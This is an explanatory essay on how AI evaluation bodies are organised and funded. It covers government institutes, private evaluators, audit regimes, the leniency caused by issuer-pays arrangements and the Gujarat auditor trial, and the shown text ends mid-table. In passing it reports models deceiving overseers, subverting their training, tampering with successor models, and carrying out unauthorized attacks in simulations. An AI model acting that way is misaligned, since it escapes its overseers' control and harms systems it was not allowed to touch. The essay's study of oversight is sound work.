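# Institutional Design of AI Evaluation Bodies: Who Tests AI Systems and by Which Standards

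## What AI evaluation bodies do and which ones exist

An AI evaluation body is an organization that tests AI systems, or checks how the companies that build them manage risk, so that others can act on the results. Some are government bodies, some are nonprofits, and a growing number are for-profit companies. Large AI developers also have their own teams that do similar work. Britain set up the first government institute in November 2023, and people still disagree about who should do the testing and who should pay for it.

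Suppose a developer announces a new frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and says it is safe to release. The company reports that its staff tried to get the model to help with a biological weapon and got little out of it, that the model's filters stop most dangerous requests, and that the company followed its own safety policy throughout. A minister reads this and wants to know whether the country faces a new threat. A hospital director is considering using the model to summarize patients' notes. An insurer has to price the hospital's liability if a summary leaves out an allergy.

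Developers know their own models best, and *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), acknowledged that companies' internal testing was more mature than external testing at the time. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, since people who evaluate themselves may be more lenient than outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer's staff cannot foresee every risk their model poses to outsiders, and that a company in a hurry to launch pressures its safety team to test less or sign off early. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because the manufacturer certified too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

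It would not help much for developers to publish everything, because some details, such as exactly how a tester got past a filter, are dangerous to publish, others are trade secrets, and most need an expert to interpret them. Ministers, hospitals and insurers therefore need someone with the skill and access to examine AI systems on their behalf. There is some evidence that this helps. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed before launch. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British testers found dozens of vulnerabilities. However, that count comes from a government annual report and does not show how many of the flaws the developers' own staff would have caught anyway.

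A single outside evaluation will not serve the minister, the hospital and the insurer equally well. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should hold only for the version, use and setting that the evaluator examined. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. On this view, a weapons test that reassures the minister is no evidence about how the model handles patients' notes. Brundage and colleagues would start with the model itself, because a fix there improves every product built on it, and because a check of the hospital's product is fully credible only if someone has also checked the underlying model. The two positions are more compatible than their emphasis suggests,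 since the hospital needs checks of both the model and the product. The insurer probably does too, and without either, some insurers have excluded AI harms from their policies.

### The terms

An *evaluation* is an empirical test or structured assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In the case above, a team of biologists might ask the model several hundred questions about handling viruses and compare its answers with those of trained virologists, or spend two weeks trying to get around its filters through prompting. The evaluation produces a measurement, and deciding whether the result is low enough for release is a separate step.

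*Verification* is a narrower term, which Brundage and colleagues use for confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model. A verifier might also check the developer's logs to confirm that staff tested the version now going on sale and not an earlier, weaker one. The British Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) similarly describes AI verification as checking claims about how developers have built, tested and assessed their systems.

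An *audit* checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, and may draw on evaluations and verifications. The auditor in this case would check whether staff followed the company's safety policy. NTIA says an audit should cover, among other things, whether someone with enough authority, and no direct part in building or running the system, reviewed it internally. Where no agreed standard exists, NTIA expects auditors to weigh many factors, and readers then need to know the audit's scope and method to interpret its verdict. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed a report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had assessed the risk of sabotage by its own AI. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

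*Certification* is a written statement from an outside body that a product or system meets a fixed set of requirements. The hospital director would most like a certificate that covers this version of the summarizing tool for clinical use, because it would save reading a technical report. But the requirements have to be settled before anything can be certified, and that hasn't happened for most uses of AI.

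*Accreditation* is formal recognition by a higher body that an evaluator is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. It applies to the tester, not the model. An accreditor can tell a good testing laboratory from a bad one, which the hospital cannot do. People often use "accreditation" and "certification" interchangeably. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service could "certify" firms that test AI, which strictly speaking would be accreditation.

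*Regulation* means binding rules that a public authority can enforce. An evaluator may find that a model gives real help with a weapon and still have no power to stop its launch. A government minister has that power only if a law grants it. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was an appeal to the companies, whereas a regulator would have issued an order.

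### The roles, and which of them go together

A working system of evaluation needs people to fill seven roles.

| Role | What the holder does | Who it might be in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model and makes the safety claim | The company |
| Evaluator | Tests the model or checks the claim | A government institute or a private laboratory |
| Standard-setter | Writes the methods and criteria | A committee that defines "little help" with a weapon |
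| Accreditor | Decides who is fit to evaluate | A national accreditation service |
| Regulator | Makes binding rules and enforces them | An agency with power to block a release |
| Funder | Pays for the work | The developer, the state, a charity |
| User of findings | Acts on the result | The minister, the hospital, the insurer |

Kalkar and colleagues would add a referee for disputes over what evaluators may see, and an administrator to hold and distribute the money.

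One organization can hold several of these roles without much harm. Car safety is the usual example. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is evaluator, standard-setter and regulator at once, which is tolerable because it doesn't sell cars. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the agency crashes cars into walls, analyzes what happens to the dummies, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

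AI evaluators often write the tests they run. This is hard to avoid for now, because the people who know how to build good tests are mostly the people who use them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a free testing framework called Inspect, which other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted. Shared tools save newcomers a lot of money, but a blind spot in a tool affects everyone who relies on it.

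Other combinations of roles cause more trouble, most obviously developer and evaluator, with evaluator and accreditor nearly as bad. Much of the current debate concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a public authority approves to check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues hold that an IVO cannot credibly vouch for its own staff, methods or official status. They would also have lawmakers, not IVOs, decide which risks call for government action. When the developer is also the funder, it can reward a lenient evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select, and proposes a single clearinghouse for both accreditation and funding. Combining the two looks like a smaller problem than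 the one it would solve, although evaluators would then depend on one office for both their accreditation and their income.

One less familiar arrangement combines evaluating AI systems with championing the industry. CAISSI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's jobs are to serve as industry's main point of contact in government, lead tests for dangerous capabilities, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Staff who both test models and defend American technology have a reason to hope that American models do well. In the center's defense, its agreements with developers are voluntary, and companies might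 not sign them with an office they saw as hostile.

### The bodies as they stand in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, is the best established of the government institutes. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff, who test models before and after release, research safeguards, and publish findings about named products. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute has no legal power to demand a model from anyone, but ministers do use its work. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could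 outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported his warning alongside the institute's judgment that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

CAISSI has changed its name twice and has no permanent head. It concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It works with private firms too. In October 2026, the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. DualChem was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

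The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers behind it that the other two lack. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and fine providers who break the rules.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organizations in ten other countries, many of which had British help. Their forms vary. Japan placed its institute in a government technology agency in 2024. Singapore gave the job to a center at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea to a state electronics research institute. Canada's institute, which opened in November 2024, works largely by funding research. In January 2025, India announced a network of universities and other partners rather than a single laboratory. Kenya belongs to the international network that links many of these bodies,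 and it has taken part in the network's shared testing exercises. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was formed in February 2025 as a coalition of existing universities and research institutes.

Evaluators outside government tend to specialize. METR measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can finish on their own. Apollo Research, one of the British groups that grew up around UK AISI, tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and SecureBio works on biological risks. Together, these groups cover models' capabilities and, increasingly, their tendencies. Brundage and colleagues found far less outside work on how AI companies govern themselves or whether their safeguards work in practice.

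Larger commercial firms are now entering the field. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, itself an AI developer, worked with the consulting company Accenture to create a full-service AI evaluation practice. Developers' own teams still supply much of what the public knows about a new model, usually in a "system card", the technical report released with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried testing each other's models.

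### From company promises to the first laws

In 2023, outside testing depended almost entirely on promises. Leading American developers agreed under President Joe Biden to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department, which later became CAISI, and to follow its testing guidelines, according to ABC News. Britain's institute came out of the first AI Safety Summit that November. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* recalls that governments at the summit concluded that powerful AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Other governments followed over the next year or so. Yet Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, participation was still voluntary, only a few developers took part, and evaluators relied on those companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

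In 2026, Connecticut, Illinois and California passed measures on private auditors and verifiers. That September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories. These steps have not replaced the promises of 2023. In the same month, President Donald Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires large developers to undergo audits, and its requirement does not start until 2028.

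## Dividing evaluations among public bodies, private firms and developers

Developers do most of the testing of their own models, and most rules let them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some offer a choice, so the two groups overlap. Hardly anyone wants developers to stop testing, but people disagree about which tests someone else should also do, and whether that should be a government institute or a private evaluator.

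### The case for each kind of evaluator

Developers have two strong advantages in testing their own models. Their staff know how they trained the model and can look inside it, and they can test it long before outsiders see it. Early testing matters because some of the worst failures could happen before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model might already have tampered with its successor while the company was using it internally. Apollo wants earlier access for itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

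The case for letting developers judge their own models also assumes that they will look hard for bad news and report it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) likens this to letting companies audit their own accounts or drug firms approve their own drugs. The comparison is apt, and it also suggests that developers could test their own models and have a regulator judge the results, as drug firms do with their trials. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest a smaller remedy, having a developer's internal auditors report to its board rather than its managers. Even that may be more than low-risk uses need. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's own tests, or proof that it follows its sector's existing rules, can sometimes be enough.

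Private markets can usually add testers faster than a ministry can, and a firm that tests only for biological risk should become good at it. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders who work with several developers can compare them and pass on what works. These advantages depend on private evaluators having the access they need and being free to criticize developers. As of December 2025, most had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send prompts to the model and read its answers but not inspect its internal workings. Researchers who probe models also risk losing their access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Evaluators that depend on developers' fees also have a reason to keep developers happy.

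Government institutes can get security clearances, work with classified data and, where the law allows, demand documents. They don't need repeat business from developers, and voters can hold the ministers above them to account. Their weakness is hiring: Brundage and colleagues expect most governments to struggle to build and keep enough expertise, and *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* argues that regulators rarely know enough to design the criteria. That seems too pessimistic. Stein and colleagues note that agencies in other industries have developed the skills their mandates required, even when they had to compete with private employers, and Britain's institute has done so for AI, though it tends to take a while.

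### The three-step logic

Other industries have already made this choice in different ways. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. For each regime, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, the public regulator is heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses the auditors.

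They then looked for conditions that go along with public involvement. Four of these make up what they call "criticality":

- how uncertain the risks are
- how badly they could hurt third parties
- how much it costs to verify a company's claims
- how sensitive the information is that auditors must see

They also scored market concentration, public attention and the rarity of the skills involved. Most scores rely on proxies, such as typical salary for rarity of skills. On a scale from 1 to 3, nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 across all factors and aviation 2.43, while accounting and radio devices both averaged 1.43. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where criticality and market concentration were high.

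The rule they draw from this has three steps. The first is to ask how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or if auditors must handle sensitive material, the auditor should be a public body or a private firm that a public body appoints. The developer may choose the auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test follows a standard procedure. The second step is to assess efficiency, which depends on who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them soonest, and on how many audits there are to do. A large number of audits favors private firms, as long as the work doesn't require sensitive information. The third step is to use these answers to choose a type of auditor.

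Under this rule, public bodies would take a direct part in AI tests that concern critical risks, such as those to national security, and that need sensitive information and "gray-box" or "white-box" access (a partial or full view of the model's inner workings). Stein and colleagues picture joint teams of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Private firms under public oversight could audit a developer's governance and security, where other industries have established methods, and run benchmarks that need only black-box access.

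Another reason Stein and colleagues give for keeping the state involved is that private insiders do not always share what they learn. They cite oil companies' research on climate change and the auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal.

The paper also estimates how many staff public bodies would need. For each American regulator, it divides the number of staff who do audit work by the revenue of the industry the regulator oversees, then multiplies the result by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024.

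| US regime | Public staff on audits | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings, radio devices, accounting | 30 or fewer | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction like the US will need hundreds of public auditors if AI stays as critical and as concentrated as the industries at the top of the table.

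The individual figures are shaky, as the paper acknowledges. The nuclear estimate scales 40 people up to as many as 2,000 because it divides staff by the small market for protecting nuclear plants from hackers, not by sales of nuclear power. The aviation estimate, by contrast, uses the revenue of the commercial aircraft business. The nuclear row also contains an error. The appendix lists 36 staff and a market of $0.36 billion, which makes 100 staff per billion dollars, but the calculation uses 67. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of audits. If AI companies doubled their sales without releasing more models, the method would double its staff estimate.

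A second estimate in the appendix is more convincing because it is based on the labor needed to test one model, which eleven people with experience of AI audits helped estimate. If AI turns out to be highly critical, each of four intensive kinds of test would occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, whereas automated benchmarks would occupy one to three people for a week. The four intensive tests would together take 40 to 400 person-months per model. Testing ten models a year would therefore occupy roughly 33 to 333 people full time, so "hundreds" is possible but near the upper end of the range.

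### Whether the comparison holds for AI

The nine cases show who audits what, but Stein and colleagues say they did not measure whether the arrangements work. Aviation gives reason for caution. It ranks near the top for public involvement, yet the regulator left too much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. A country could adopt aviation's formal rules for AI and still end up with developers evaluating their own systems.

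AI's place in the ranking is also unclear, because its average score runs from 1.7 to 2.86 depending on what one assumes about its dangers. The low end is just above credit ratings, and the high end is above nuclear cybersecurity. So the comparison gives a skeptic no reason to think AI needs aviation-style audits, and is only useful for choosing a kind of auditor if one already thinks AI is that dangerous. Some of the scores are also odd. The appendix rates information about radio devices as highly sensitive, while the main text partly attributes their private audits to the information being less sensitive. Medical software gets a low sensitivity rating even though its public regulator is deeply involved.

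The analogy is weakest on speed. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks because the company keeps changing the system. An agency that takes a year to recruit a specialist will have trouble keeping up, however independent it is.

However, the comparison holds up well on market concentration. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a public body could plausibly examine each of them, which it could never do for every maker of radio devices. In aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote clearer guidelines and gradually let private auditors do more. AI has few settled procedures to hand over yet, which is a fairly good argument for governments to run some difficult tests themselves now, even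 if they plan to leave most of the work to private firms later.

### Designing, running and interpreting a test

Testing an AI system involves choosing what to test, building and running the test, and judging what the results mean, and different organizations can do each of these jobs. Scale's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, is an example. According to FedScoop, the government chose the subject, and Scale built the 600 questions in partnership with CAISSI and ran them on about 30 models. The models got about half of the questions right, and the best model got about 67%. They usually answered a question even when they recognized that it might have a harmful use. Scale's head of policy said that the government has to judge whether this amounts to a security problem.

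The jobs of designing, running and interpreting a test can't always be separated neatly. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that people often need to know how a test was built to interpret its result. If a model doesn't produce a dangerous answer, for instance, it may be safe, or the tester may have asked badly. Designing a test by trial and error on a particular model can also require as much access as running it. And somebody has to keep the questions secret, because developers may otherwise end up training their models on them. Scale withheld DualChem's data for this reason. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST has its own platform that grades models on exclusive data.

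The memo is mainly about test design and describes four approaches. A government institute can design the test alone, which protects secrets and independence but is expensive and does little to build expertise elsewhere. It can hire outside experts to work with it, though this requires some coordination. Governments or AI companies can give grants to outside groups, which encourages experiments and lets several groups check one another's work, but the funder has less control over quality. Finally, the AI company can design the test itself, which is cheap and draws on the most knowledge, but the company has an obvious interest in an easy test.

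To choose among these, Thurnherr and colleagues promise nine criteria in their abstract and number eight in the text. Four of them concern the risk:

- the expertise needed to understand it
- the secrecy of the information involved
- the urgency of having a test
- how strongly the designer's incentives favor preventing the harm

The other four concern the method:

- the access to the model that designers need
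- the cost of development
- the technical skill required
- how easily someone else can verify that the test works

Decision-makers first rule out everyone who could not design the test, then choose among the rest based on speed and independence. A company with a conflict of interest can remain a candidate if a public body would be able to spot a bad test. This condition allows governments to use developers' knowledge without having to trust their motives.

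### Two tests, two evaluators

Thurnherr and colleagues consider two versions of a test for whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they reach different conclusions about who should handle each. In one version, testers find out whether the model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. They need extensive access to get past the model's safeguards and draw out this information, and they may need classified information even to design the test. Few people outside government could do that, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign the design to a public institute.

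The other version is a human uplift study, which measures how much a model adds to what people could already do. Researchers might give novices a harmless laboratory task, let half of them use the model, and compare how far each group gets. Such a study requires biologists but no secret information, and it requires special access to the model only if the developer plans to release the weights. The memo therefore recommends that governments fund several outside groups to design these studies, and perhaps require developers to produce studies that others can verify. Few governments have acted on the idea. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found human uplift testing only twice in its sample, in the EU's Code of Practice and in the British institute's approach to evaluations.

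With the design settled, the rule of Stein and colleagues can help decide who should run the test and judge its results. The possible harm is enormous, the risk is uncertain, and detailed results could guide an attacker. Few models need the test, so volume is not an obstacle. A public body, or a firm it appoints, should therefore run the version with deep access, while the developer supplies the model and engineering help. A private laboratory can run the uplift study under a government contract. In both cases a public body should judge the result, since it may have to weigh that result against intelligence that nobody else can see.

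Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, and older applicants seem to get fewer interviews. A tester could submit pairs of applications that differ only in age and compare the rankings, then check the employer's records to see whom it invited. Stein and colleagues exclude product audits from their analysis, and Thurnherr and colleagues do not discuss hiring, so applying their rules here stretches them somewhat.

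There is a fairly clear case for having private auditors test the tools that employers use to rank job applicants. The main reason is the number of tests. A clean result for one employer may not hold for the next, which uses different settings and attracts different applicants, so each employer would need its own test. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said that their organizations used AI in at least one business function. A government institute could never test every employer. Private auditors could also do the work, since many private firms employ people who know statistics and employment law. They would need the tool's rankings and the employer's records, but not access to the inside of the model. Nothing about the test is classified, although applicants' personal data needs protection.

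The rule lets an employer choose its own auditor only where the testing procedure is standardized, and in hiring it isn't. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records an objection from HRPA, a human-resources association, that the government should not require outside audits in employment because there were no mature and accepted standards for measuring bias in AI. The lack of standards is a weak reason to have no audits, since people partly learn what a good standard looks like by doing them, but it is a better reason to have a public authority design part of the audit. Someone has to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and an employer that made that decision could choose a measure its tool would pass. If the public authority sets the measure, a private auditor can report results against it, and a regulator or court can settle disputes.

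Cost and cooperation remain problems. In comments to NTIA, a technology center at the US Chamber of Commerce said an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, too much for a small business. One thorough audit of the vendor's tool, plus a lighter check of each employer's settings and records, would cost less, but it would require vendors to hand over information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on the software company FAST Enterprises for data about its algorithm and failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely answers.

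The bioweapon test suits a government institute because it requires secrecy and deep access. Seriousness alone isn't the reason, since the uplift study concerns the same catastrophe and private groups can design and run it. The hiring test is less suited to a government institute because of the volume of testing involved.

### Objections

Some critics see the public share of this arrangement as a secretive monopoly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes an American executive order under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets a classified standard for AI models' cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. No qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Other parts of the American system are also opaque. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the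 White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August. ABC News reported that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. It concedes that this would take extra time, but these centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and defense contracts. Their funding doesn't come from AI developers, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, the agency whose standard they would be checking. They would therefore be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. For classified tests, some concentration of power is probably unavoidable. For everything else, Thurnherr and colleagues favor a range of private evaluators with different funders, so that one institute's budget cut or political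 trouble doesn't stop the work.

A more practical complaint is that three kinds of evaluator will repeat one another's work and take up a great deal of specialists' time. Some repetition is worthwhile, because methods are new and a surprising result is more believable when a second team gets it independently. Teams gain much less from collecting the same documents or writing their own versions of the same audit standard, and commenters told NTIA that a shared standards board could avoid duplicate standards. Brundage and colleagues add that trusted audits save work for the hospitals and agencies that buy AI systems, each of which would otherwise have to investigate the underlying model itself.

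Later events pose the most serious challenge to the 2024 division of labor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. A month later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a four-month project in which six of its staff would work inside OpenAI and study models during training and internal use. Private evaluators have thus gained the kind of access that Stein and colleagues wanted to reserve for public bodies or their appointees.

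One reply is that developers grant this access and can limit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. A public body with legal powers would not depend on a company's goodwill, though for now that argument applies to the EU AI Office and hardly any other body.

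The new arrangements also show that an evaluation can require deep access without requiring secrecy, although the two tend to appear together in the 2024 analysis. Apollo wants to know whether models try to subvert their own training. Finding out requires deep access to the developer but not to state secrets, so a private team can do it if its access is secure. Testing a model's knowledge of advanced weapons may require both kinds of access, and the case for a public evaluator is still strong there.

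## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic chose METR to examine its models from the inside, and OpenAI chose Apollo Research. Both evaluators are well regarded, but a developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a different one next year. An evaluator is financially independent to the extent that the developer cannot raise or lower its income in response to what it finds. That depends on four things:

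- who selects the evaluator
- who pays it
- whether its fee or its future work depends on the result
- whether it sells other services to the developer or holds its shares

One party may choose the evaluator while another pays. If a regulator picks the evaluator and bills the developer, the developer has little influence over the evaluator even though it pays. An unpaid evaluator may be more dependent on the developer than this one if the developer picked it and can deny it access to the next model.

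### The incentive to be lenient

Suppose a developer needs an outside assessment of every new model and can choose among many private evaluators. When a result is ambiguous, lenient evaluators give the developer the benefit of the doubt, while strict ones report a problem. Suppose also that developers rehire lenient evaluators 90% of the time and strict ones 50% of the time. If *p* is the chance of being rehired after each job, the expected number of jobs, counting the first, is 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*). A lenient evaluator can therefore expect 10 jobs and a strict one 2. At $200,000 per job, the strict evaluator can expect to earn $1.6 million less.

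Rehiring can make the evaluation market much more lenient even if every evaluator reports honestly and none of them changes their mind. Suppose the market starts with 100 lenient and 100 strict evaluators, and each round 90% of the lenient ones and 50% of the strict ones are rehired. After three rounds, about 73 lenient evaluators still have work, but only 12 or 13 strict ones do. A code of ethics wouldn't prevent this, because no evaluator has broken it.

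Random assignment prevents an evaluator's past reports from affecting its chance of future work. If a public body draws the evaluator for each model by lot from a list of 20 qualified firms, every firm has a one-in-twenty chance of each job. But the lottery gives evaluators no reason to be careful, because a lazy firm gets as much work as a diligent one, so somebody still has to check the work.

### Credit ratings before 2008

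People call this arrangement "issuer-pays", a name that comes from credit ratings. A bank that issues a security pays an agency to rate how likely investors are to get their money back. Kalkar and colleagues write that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency would go to another. Packages of risky mortgages ended up with top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. This happened even though the US government had officially designated the agencies.

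The crisis alone can't show how much of this was due to who paid, because the agencies also had poor models of the housing market. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that help separate the causes. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Poor models can't easily explain that gap, since people in the same agency were getting better answers. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where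 the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The reforms that followed were modest. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings up front. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee for a bad rating, but the issuer can still choose another agency next time. Laws also limited the other services that auditors and rating agencies could sell to their clients. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so they tested one.

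### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire outside auditors. In the part of the system that the trial covered, private firms did the audits. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

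However, the plants chose and paid the auditors. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Plants in the old system that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. These prices were often lower than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably never took them. The board had so little faith in the reports that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

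Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues enrolled all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. They randomly placed half of the plants in each region under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance, which was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
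- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits "back-checks".
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

Near the end of the second year, the same agencies made unannounced visits to a random sample of plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

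Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a much lower reading would have looked suspicious or taken more nerve to invent. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so the improvement wasn't due to better auditors joining it.

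About six months after the last audit, a separate survey of both groups found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The board saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest auditor.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Plants could no longer dismiss an auditor for a bad report, back-checks made cheating riskier, and better pay gave auditors more to lose. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence from outside the randomized comparison that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself in the second year. The trial doesn't prove that random assignment works without checks, or that paying auditors from a pool is enough.

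### Applying the result to AI

The most useful result for AI is that the same auditors behaved differently under different rules. This suggests that an evaluator's reputation or certification is weak protection while the client hires the evaluator. Gujarat already had certified auditors, a limit on repeat engagements and severe penalties on paper.

The back-checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it at the same pipe. Two honest AI evaluators may disagree because one is better at drawing out what a model can do, or because the developer changed the model between their tests. Paying them for agreement could punish the better evaluator. Duflo and colleagues mention a possible alternative, a theoretical contract by Rahman (2012) in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports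 it. An overseer could similarly plant a flaw in an AI model and pay the evaluator for finding it. This would reward accuracy without an agreed standard, but only for the kinds of flaw the overseer thought to plant.

AI also has very few evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models, with roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. If only two groups can competently test for a particular danger, a lottery between them does little to stop developers from learning which one is easier to pass.

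A more serious difference is that AI developers can reward evaluators with access as well as money. Gujarat required plants to have an audit, and plants in the trial had to use the auditor assigned to them. Most AI developers take part voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep access to future models. Paying every evaluator from a central pool would leave this pressure in place unless the law also required developers to give the assigned evaluator access.

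### Other ways to move the money

Kalkar and colleagues collected precedents from other industries. The table sets most of these beside philanthropy and taxes.

| Model | Who pays | Who controls the money | Who picks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for the US audit overseer (PCAOB) | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | The PCAOB, under the Securities and Exchange Commission | Each company still hires its own auditor |
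| Drug-review user fees | Drug companies, by law | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Nobody, since the FDA does the review |
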